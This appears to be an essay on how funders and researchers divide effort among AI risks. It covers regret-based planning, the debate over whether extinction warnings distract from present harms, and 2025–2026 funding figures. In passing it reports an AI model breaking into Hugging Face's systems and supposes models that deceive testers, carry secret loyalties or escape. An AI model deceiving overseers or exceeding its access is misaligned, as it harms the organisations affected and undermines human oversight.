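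Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Some measures strengthen society in general, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets. Others give governments the expertise and information they need to respond. Still others include early-warning systems, reports of AI accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor call all of these measures "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be like.

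Their last group includes openly released models and competition between regulators. These would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is hard to justify without some estimate of how likely superintelligence is. If they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving next year, releasing the most capable models would be reckless. So when a policy has serious dangers on both sides, the decision still depends on probabilities, even if nobody writes them down.

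The term "no regret" also doesn't account for what else the money could do. Supporting local newspapers may be useful in every future, yet do much less good than another project at the same price. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is most convincing for laws that cost little, such as whistleblower protection.

They were relaxed about takeover partly because they expected organisations to make a system prove itself in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. That reason was also weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone deciding to trust it with them. But the break-in is also a good argument for better defences and accident reporting, which are among the measures they recommend.

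One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, rejects their premise but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct. The critic believes attackers will soon have much better AI, so defenders need it too. Support for a policy from people with opposite reasons is a good sign. The agreement has limits, though, because the critic also wants the West to keep control of the technology's direction, which would be difficult if anyone could download the best models.

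### Three plans in three futures

Robust decision-making is a more systematic way to choose without reliable probabilities. Planners test each plan against many possible futures, look for those in which it fails badly, and then revise it or choose another. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in almost every future to one that does brilliantly if a single forecast is right. Water authorities, for example, can use this approach to plan reservoirs when nobody knows how much rain will fall fifty years from now.

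Suppose a foundation can spend its whole budget on alignment, all of it on resilience, or half on each. It gives a 60% probability to a future in which AI systems try to take over, 20% to one in which a small group tries to seize power with obedient AI, and 20% to one in which AI changes society slowly without either attempt. The scores below are in invented units of good, and a plan's "regret" is how far its score falls below the highest score any plan gets in the same future.

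| Plan | Attempted AI takeover | Attempted coup | Slow change | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All alignment | 100 | 10 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 40 |
| All resilience | 30 | 40 | 40 | 34 | 30 | 70 |
| Half each | 75 | 30 | 25 | 56 | 25 | 25 |

Alignment has the highest expected value. Resilience is the safest choice for avoiding a very low score, since it never scores below 30. Splitting the budget has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 25 units behind the best plan. Under robust decision-making, the choice depends on the minimum acceptable score. If every future must score at least 25, both resilience and the split qualify, but if the minimum is 30, only resilience does.

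Expected value can favour the split too. If the other two futures are equally likely, the split has the highest expected value when the chance of an attempted takeover is between about 22% and 47%. Resilience has the highest expected value below that range, and alignment does above it. Two funders who agree on every score in the table could therefore choose different plans because they disagree about the chance of an attempted takeover.

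If the foundation minimises regret, adding a plan it doesn't want can, oddly, change its choice among the others. Suppose it hears about a labour campaign that would do 100 units of good under slow change and none in the other futures. The campaign has the lowest expected value of all four plans, so the foundation is unlikely to pick it. But its high score under slow change raises the split's largest regret to 75, while resilience's stays at 70, so the foundation would switch from the split to resilience.

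The philosopher Toby Ord has a simpler objection. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among fourteen common mistakes. He means people who avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work pointless halfway through. Feeling foolish later doesn't mean the decision was wrong. In the interview itself, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. A project that starts to produce results after five years therefore loses about a fifth of its expected value, which is a small loss if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker one.

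Ord is talking about a feeling, whereas the regret in the table measures good that the foundation failed to do. Both have the fault that an unlikely outcome can decide the choice. Even if an attempted takeover had only a 1% chance, minimising regret would still select the split from the three plans in the table, although resilience would then do over 40% more good in expectation.

### Specialists in a shared portfolio

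Even if AI safety as a whole should spread its effort across many risks, each person doesn't need to work on all of them. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of approaches, and he objects to giving everyone the same career advice. People should probably work on whatever they are well placed to do, such as improving a safety test this month or taking a rare chance to build an international institution.

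The main reason for people to specialize in different risks is that each field takes years to learn. Suppose two people each have ten years to work, and it takes four years to become useful in either alignment or arms-control law. If each learns one field, they have six useful years apiece, or twelve in total. If both learn both fields, they have only two useful years apiece, or four in total. The community covers both fields either way, but it gets three times as much useful work when each person specializes.

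Foundations can organise themselves like this too. At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. He expected additional staff to add much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse want at least a few experts even on problems that can mostly wait, because someone has to notice when such a problem becomes urgent or starts to affect the others.

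A good mix may not appear by itself. If a hundred graduates read the same persuasive essay about takeover, all of them may go into alignment, even though a tenth lawyer would have been more useful than a ninetieth alignment researcher. Graduates need to know what the others are doing, and funders can help by offering jobs in neglected fields. Specialists also tend to think their own field deserves more effort, so it helps to have some people whose job is to compare fields.

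### Why a charity isn't an investor

The word "portfolio" comes from finance, and the comparison with investing can mislead. Someone with $1 million in savings would be unwise to bet it all on a coin toss that pays $2.2 million, even though she would gain on average, because losing everything would hurt her far more than the extra money would help.

Suppose a charity can save 100 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 220. The gamble saves 110 people on average, and the last person saved matters as much as the first. Karnofsky argues that a charity that does no good suffers no further harm comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. On this reasoning, a foundation shouldn't spread its grants just to make its results more predictable.

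Some people would still choose to save the 100, and they may have good reasons. But caution about humanity's future wouldn't necessarily lead them to spread their money. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes has a reason to spend more on preventing extinction or permanent tyranny, and less on problems people could recover from.

So the argument for spreading rests mostly on diminishing returns. These depend on total spending on a problem, which a small donor barely changes. Karnofsky thinks worldview diversification makes no sense for an individual who gives $100 a year, or even $100,000. Coefficient Giving also thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area. The argument is much stronger for governments and very large foundations, which can use up the best opportunities in a field.

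Working on several problems also has practical advantages. A foundation that already employs people who understand coups can respond quickly if its view of the risk changes. It can also apply lessons from causes where results come sooner. These advantages justify keeping small programmes in several fields, but they don't show that any of them should be large.

### Spreading too thin

Returns sometimes start to diminish only after a project reaches a minimum size. Suppose an AI inspectorate needs $20 million a year for enough experts and computing power to test even one advanced model. A fund with $100 million could pay for five projects of that size for a year. If it divided the money equally among ten, none would have enough to do its work.

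A large foundation should therefore spread its money across only as many problems as it can support properly. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk and help the field grow. He was estimating where returns start to fall sharply, and some projects need far less. Money from other funders also counts towards the minimum. If the inspectorate already has $15 million, the next $5 million gets it running and may be the best grant available.

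Political effort can be even harder to divide. Ten campaigns that each get one meeting with a minister may achieve nothing, while one campaign with ten meetings might change a law. People worried about many risks can partly avoid this problem by supporting a measure that helps with several of them. A strong whistleblower law, for example, would protect an engineer who reports that a model deceives its testers or that an executive has given it a secret loyalty, and a payroll clerk who reports that software is underpaying staff. But a general law won't solve technical problems such as aligning a superintelligence or developing a vaccine against an engineered virus, so those still need large programmes of their own.

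## Does attention to one risk take it from another?

Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru think warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, publicity about AI takeover indirectly harms people such as the victims of biased software. People who work on different AI risks have much less reason to fight each other if it is wrong. In 2023 both sides mostly stated their view without testing it.

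A test has to specify what kind of attention it means, because worry, airtime, committee hours and grant money behave differently.

### Where one gain has to be another's loss

| Level | What is limited | How several AI risks could gain at once |
|---|---|---|
| Individual concern | Nothing has a fixed total | Fear of one AI risk makes people take others more seriously |
| News coverage | Space and reporters' time | AI stories replace stories on other subjects |
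| Political agendas | Hearings, drafting time and votes | One bill covers several risks, or AI takes time from other subjects |
| Funding | Each donor's budget | New donors arrive, or existing ones move money into AI |
| Careers | Each person's working hours | New people enter the field |

Attention to one AI risk has to take attention from another only if someone has already fixed the total for AI, as when a committee has one AI hearing left this year and must choose its subject. People disagree about how often the total is fixed.

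Comparing attention before and after a warning can also mislead. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, all on discrimination and jobs. After a wave of extinction warnings, it spends 20 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on takeover. Present harms now get 12 hours, so their share has fallen from 100% to 60% while their time has grown by a fifth. Critics can cite the smaller share and defenders the extra hours, but neither figure shows whether the warnings took time from present harms. That depends on how many hours present harms would have had without the warnings. If a scandal over biased software would have brought them 15 hours anyway, the warnings reduced the time spent on present harms by 3 hours.

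Few critics explain how the distraction is supposed to happen. The Noema essay does, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can focus on one thing. But its main concern is problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics. It also says that talk of rogue superintelligence could usefully draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general, although such talk might backfire.

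### Three experiments on what people worry about

The best evidence on individual concern is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered their hypotheses for all three so that they could not choose them after seeing the results.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

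In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2, that May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about the two separately. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale.

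| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, as the writers intended. They did not think it less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1 they thought it more capable of this too, though the evidence for this increase was weaker in Study 3.

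The awkward result is from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42). Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their p-values. After the adjustment, the p-value for this result was 0.051, just above the 5% threshold.

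The result still deserves attention, although it missed the significance threshold by a thousandth. It may reflect contrast, because losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction, and that would be a real form of distraction. The same participants also rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, but that effect was far from significant after adjustment.

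But Study 3 was larger and did not repeat the result. Its p-value suggests that the true effect there probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Study 3 also differed from the earlier study in having no British participants and asking people to rate every statement instead of one per category, so the contrast effect could exist in some settings and not others. Overall, the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual concern and fairly weak evidence against a small one.

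They also have limits that matter for allocation. Participants saw one set of headlines once, whereas real coverage can go on for months. The fieldwork took place in the first half of 2024, long before the alarm of September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi also measured attitudes rather than the budgets a funder wants to know about.

The rating scales also can't show which risk a person would put first, because anyone can give every risk a high score. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. It's more likely that people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything serious than that they think human extinction matters about as much as biased software.

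The control group also makes the study less likely to find a distraction effect, because it compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. That comparison measures the effect of adding a story to a newspaper. An editor with only one slot has to replace a story, and readers then lose whatever they would have learned from it. Finally, the distraction hypothesis covers only one direction. People worried about takeover might also want to know whether constant news about deepfakes and layoffs makes readers less concerned about extinction.

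When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said publicly that he had been wrong to believe the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the argument's claim about individual opinion from its claim about the coalitions that influence policy, and thought events had supported neither. In his view, advocates of AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

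### Governments' agendas since 2023

Narayanan's main example was the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which it would probably have neglected if the statement had pushed present harms off the agenda. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and several other present or near-term harms. These bills are weaker evidence than the order, because introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time.

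The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, suggests that attention to one risk can take it from another. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down problems such as bias, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better.

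Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reject that reassurance. They argue that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among rich democracies, overemphasised technical safety and catastrophic risk. In their view, this drew attention away from pressing social problems and left a "visibility gap" between what AI was doing to people and what governments were discussing. To help close this gap, they reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage.

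Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms that got little time at the summit, but it doesn't show that discussing extinction took time away from those harms. Showing that would require a comparison with an earlier agenda, or with what the British government would have done otherwise, which might well have been to hold no summit at all. Their structured literature search also ended in July 2023, too early to detect much, if any, effect of that spring's warnings on research.

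Their complaint is strongest for the two days of the summit itself, when time was fixed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that international AI conferences still focused on safety in 2024, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. That shift did not necessarily give present harms more time, since governments could spend it on attracting investment instead.

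### Searches, followers and grants

Google searches give a rough idea of what the public is curious about. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before, though searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. The rise by itself proves little, because ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general.

A simple statistical model can try to remove the effect of that general curiosity. After this adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with rises of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI affects both kinds of search,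 which can't be quite right. For instance, if novelists sue an AI company in a week with little news about extinction, it will look as if less attention to existential risk increased interest in copyright.

Newer figures suggest that there was never much public attention for extinction risk to take from other AI risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the big events of 2023 and afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

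The critics gained a bigger audience in 2023. People who work on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring warnings than before, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each saw a sudden jump. I suspect this happened because journalists covering the extinction statement needed someone to disagree with it. A large following is useful to an advocate but doesn't fund investigations.

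Some grants for work on present harms grew after the extinction statement of May 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

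These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They are less informative about crowding out, because foundations take months to decide on a grant, and a foundation that was never going to fund alignment research would not have cut other grants to pay for it. Funders that support both kinds of work, such as AI companies, would provide better evidence. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, complained in September 2025 that concern about superintelligence was already influencing where resources went. It pointed to grants that OpenAI had offered since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman systems. But OpenAI might otherwise have spent that money on computing power rather than on work addressing other risks.

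Headlines may affect research and careers less than legal obligations do, which *Brainrot* lists among the influences on companies' priorities. An engineer who keeps a chatbot within anti-discrimination law will still have that job however much newspapers write about extinction. University researchers have more freedom, and a doctoral student who chooses alignment over fairness is a loss to fairness research, unless she would otherwise have gone to work at a bank.

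### What environmentalists argue about

People who doubt the distraction hypothesis sometimes point to the environmental movement. Campaigners who warn of runaway climate change share a cause with people who protect birds and rivers, and they are seldom accused of taking attention from each other. Air pollution is the most useful case, because it contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide and comes largely from the same fuels as climate change. Its share of deaths has fallen in high-income countries over the past three decades, even as climate change became a dominant concern. But it might have fallen faster if climate change hadn't competed for attention, and rich countries had done much of the work of cleaning up their air before they started to worry about the climate.

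The comparison is more useful for explaining why the quarrel over AI is so bitter. Nearly everyone who cares about rivers also believes in climate change, but many people who care about AI discrimination don't believe in AI takeover. Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments from podcasts, pairing each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one. They found that 82% of these pairs contradicted each other outright, compared with 37% for jobs.

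Much of the argument about distraction is about how likely a takeover is, which evidence about attention can't settle. Someone who puts the chance at zero will see any time spent on takeover as wasted, whether or not it would otherwise have gone to fairness research, while someone who puts it at 10% may think a little diversion is worthwhile.

### Which messages move people

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. People could easily mistake this test for evidence of crowding out.

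Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest it scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can, by contrast, picture a child growing too attached to a chatbot.

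The ranking is probably right about persuasion, though choosing a message in a survey takes much less effort than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The study can't show that one concern displaces another, because each of its questions must produce one winner and one loser. The scores wouldn't change if every message became twice as alarming. A theme can also be bad at recruiting people without reducing their concern about other themes. To test for distraction, the study would have had to measure what people thought about jobs before and after they read about extinction, which it didn't do.

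The result does give campaigners worried about takeover a reason to talk about other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks. Whether the regulation would reduce those risks depends on what it requires. A limit on how long children can talk to chatbots does nothing about a system that deceives its testers, but an agency that inspects AI companies could deal with both problems.

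### The autumn of 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were something like a natural experiment, but without a control group. One of Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic drew 24.1 million views, and his thread soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Americans voted eight weeks later. If the public had a fixed amount of attention for AI, candidates should have said less about its everyday effects.

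The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Job losses and children's use of chatbots were also the themes that did best in the message test.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which extinction talk drives present harms out of politics. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings cost present harms nothing, because all these worries were already growing:

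- Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025.
- In March 2026, 70% told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would mean fewer job opportunities, compared with 56% the previous April.
- Opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the four months to July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026).
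- Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29% of people in a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, ahead of job losses at 21%.

Candidates who had read polls like these in the summer had good reason to keep to their plans in the autumn. They might have talked even more about jobs if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, but nobody can observe what they would have said.

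Polls taken before and after the warnings would help if the same pollster asked the same question each time. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording makes a real difference. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it. In January, 59% of respondents told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, and in October, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Because the pollsters and the wording differed, the gap between these figures is weak evidence that opinion changed.

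The cleanest comparison comes from two Quinnipiac polls. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, a marked increase on the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, three weeks after Coxon's posts, the figure was 53%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. In the same September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So most people were worried about extinction, and about as many as in March expected harm in their own lives.

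The second number had been rising and then stopped, which a critic could raise as an objection. But the pause covers six months, and the warnings came only in the last three weeks of that period.

CBS News also polled before and after the warnings. In May, a majority expected AI to take away US jobs (CBS News, 2026). In September, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that Americans were still concerned about jobs. Extinction hadn't become the main fear either. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

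One older comparison fits the distraction hypothesis better. YouGov found that after March 2025, concern about AI ending the human race rose while the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell. But people also became slightly more worried about several other effects of AI over the same period, and people can feel safer in their jobs for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as having tried the software.

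All this concerns what voters think and what candidates tell them, not how Congress will use its time. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety did well and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. If Congress spends more time on AI, both camps could get more of it than before, but they could also compete for the same few places on a committee's calendar.

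### A study that would settle it

For funding, researchers would need the grant records of many foundations for several years before and after September 2026. People who don't know when the grants were made should sort them by the risk each addresses. The researchers should then compare foundations that fund both takeover work and work on present harms with otherwise similar foundations that never fund takeover work.

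Suppose that, after the warnings, the foundations that support both causes raise their yearly giving to work on takeover from $10 million to $18 million, and to work on present harms from $10 million to $11 million. Over the same period, the other foundations raise their giving to work on present harms from $10 million to $13 million. If the first group would have done the same without the warnings, it gave $2 million less to work on present harms than it otherwise would have, or 25 cents less for every extra dollar it gave to work on takeover.

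The second group might have given more because the first gave less, which would make the loss look bigger than it was. Researchers should therefore also track the total income of the organisations that work on present harms.

Legislative time is harder to study because a country has only one national legislature. Researchers could offer briefings on takeover to randomly chosen US state legislatures and count the hours every legislature spends on each AI risk over the next session. They would have to randomise whole legislatures, since members talk to one another, and fifty is a small sample for detecting a modest effect.

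The timing of unrelated news could provide more evidence. A warning about AI gets less coverage if it comes out in the same week as a major hurricane, which is unrelated to the warning's quality. If committees hold fewer hearings on discrimination after widely covered warnings than after those that lost coverage to hurricanes, the warnings are probably the cause.

Careers would be the easiest to study. Someone could ask new alignment researchers what they would have done otherwise, and check their answers against the other jobs they applied for. If 5 in 100 would have worked on present harms, the loss to that work is small.

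A funder could safely ignore crowding out if each new dollar for one risk took only 5 cents from work on others. At 80 cents, a publicity campaign that raised $10 million for alignment would also take $8 million from lawyers and investigators, and its backers would have to count that loss as part of the campaign's cost.

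## Where effort goes now and which risks are neglected

Charitable money for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grantmaking platform, lists 13 funders as of 1 November. Their giving totals about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026.

Both totals are rough, and some money appears in them twice because one fund passed it on to another. Much of the 2026 total is money funders expect to give. That total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is allocating to catastrophic risks in general, which may include pandemics. The 2025 total includes $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that only about $29 million of that fund's money went to AI.

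Estimates can also change a lot within months. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled the amount that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors, had moved in the first half of 2026, giving an estimate of about $354 million for the year. By November the estimate was $200 million.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026. So the list doesn't represent 13 independent judgments, and a risk could go unfunded because a few people find it unconvincing.

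### Researchers, institutes and papers

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from 100. The count covers organisations that focus on the safety of human-level AI or contribute significantly to it, and one commenter thought it missed dozens of them.

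The $566 million in funding also suggests that 1,100 people is an undercount. It works out to more than $500,000 each, even though AI companies pay some of them. But grants can cover several years or pay for computing power, so this average can't show how many people the count missed.

Company safety teams are especially hard to count, partly because the total depends on whether the definition includes engineers who train chatbots to follow instructions. One reader of the analysis estimated that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

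Government funding figures overlap with those for companies and charities. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund, has more than £27 million, but some of that came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities, and nobody has published how much each gave. Adding the fund to charitable giving would therefore count some of the money twice.

Without a figure for safety's share of published AI papers, the nearest way to compare the field's size with AI research as a whole is to count authors. For their survey *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 AI preprints from January 2020 to February 2024 and found 165,226 different authors. The 600 technical safety researchers equal about 0.4% of that number. The real share is probably higher, because many of those authors wrote one paper in four years and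 don't work on AI full-time. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' review of 167 papers on AI harms can't supply safety's share of papers, because they searched only for papers about harms.

| Measure | Date | Amount | Risks covered |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Giving by 13 AI safety funders | 2025 | about $566 million | Catastrophic AI risks, with no breakdown; some other causes |
| Expected giving by the same funders | 2026 | about $1.85 billion | As above, possibly including pandemics |
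| Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and field-building | 2025 | $351 million | Loss of control and misuse, with no breakdown |
| OpenAI Foundation's expected giving | 2026 | $250 million | Misuse, model safety and effects on young people |
| UK Alignment Project | 2026 | over £27 million | Loss of control |
| Technical safety researchers | 2025 | about 600 | Mainly loss of control |
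| Non-technical safety workers | 2025 | about 500 | Several risks, with no breakdown |
| Pledge by ten US philanthropies | November 2023 | over $200 million | Present harms, over an unstated period |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. The pledge on present harms is particularly hard to compare with annual giving because the yearly amount depends on how many years it covers. It would be $100 million a year over two years, but only $20 million a year over ten.

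### Which risks the money reaches

Loss of control gets the largest identifiable share of safety effort, but no source gives an exact figure. Much of this work also helps with other risks. For example, better security at an AI company could stop a model from escaping and stop criminals from stealing it.

Misuse has some large funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists defences against biological attacks and hacking among its priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to donate up to $100 million in 2026, works on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between AI systems.

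Manifund's descriptions of the seven biggest funders mention neither power concentration nor gradual disempowerment. That is some evidence of neglect, though a funder can support work on a problem without naming it as a priority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, divided its 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom track but recommended $31 million, more than twice the Main track's total. The Freedom track's name suggests an interest in preventing concentrated power, but the published totals don't show how much of the money went to that.

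Some kinds of work on a well-funded risk can still be neglected. Dickens estimates that work on putting safety ideas into practice, such as drafting laws and persuading officials, gets less than 10% as much money as research. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Even some technical topics get little money. A fund for research on corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

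### Should regulators and unions count?

None of these counts include labour inspectors who investigate automated scheduling or judges who hear cases about biased hiring programs, so work on social and economic risks looks scarcer than it is. The counts also leave out some of the people with the most responsibility. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues said that developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, including governments and regulators, bore the most responsibility for addressing AI risks.

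Estimates of how much money goes to each risk depend on how funders label their programmes. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, treats the economic effects of AI as part of its work on "AI resilience" but is developing a separate programme for them because the economic transition is so large. A researcher who counts only the resilience programme will miss the foundation's funding for economic effects.

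Counting everyone whose job touches a problem overstates the effort spent on it. Suppose 30 people work full-time on gradual disempowerment at AI safety organisations, and 100,000 labour economists, inspectors, judges and union officials work elsewhere. The second group spends most of its time on matters such as unpaid wages, 2% on AI, and a tenth of that 2% on whether people will keep any influence once employers no longer need them. Their relevant work then equals that of 200 full-time people.

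The same rule has to apply to alignment. Suppose 5,000 engineers outside the safety field make commercial AI systems more obedient, and a tenth of their work would also help people control a system much more capable than themselves. That would add the equivalent of 500 people to the 600 technical safety researchers. All these numbers except the 600 are invented.

| Who counts | Alignment | Gradual disempowerment |
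|---|---:|---:|
| People at AI safety organisations | 600 | 30 |
| Also others, for the relevant part of their time | 1,100 | 230 |
| Everyone whose job touches the problem | 5,600 | 100,030 |

By the narrowest count, alignment gets 20 times as much work as gradual disempowerment, and by the middle count it gets about five times as much. By the broadest count, gradual disempowerment gets 18 times as much work as alignment.

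The middle count is the right one because someone with a relevant job title doesn't help solve a problem while working on something else. Regulators, courts, economists and unions should count for the part of their time that would reduce the risk. This could be most of a discrimination lawyer's week for present harms, but it may be an hour a month for gradual disempowerment. The fractions are hard to estimate, but leaving these people out means assuming the fraction is zero.

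### When neglect is a poor guide

A neglected problem is worth more effort only if that effort would achieve something. Problems often get little money because nobody knows how to solve them. Dickens set aside AI-enabled coups and the welfare of digital minds partly because he saw "no visible path" to solving them before AI transforms the world.

That is too pessimistic about coups. A law that makes companies disclose their strongest models may be difficult to pass, but drafting one doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. The Freedom track's evaluators also recommended almost eight times the top of the fund's estimate, so they evidently found no shortage of projects worth supporting. Part of the difference may reflect a bigger budget, since the round as a whole was about twice as large as expected.

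The objection is stronger for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan. But we would also expect a lack of plans if hardly anyone had worked on the problem. It would be more discouraging if dozens of capable people had tried for years and given up. A few research grants would be a cheap way to find out whether the problem is intractable or just neglected.

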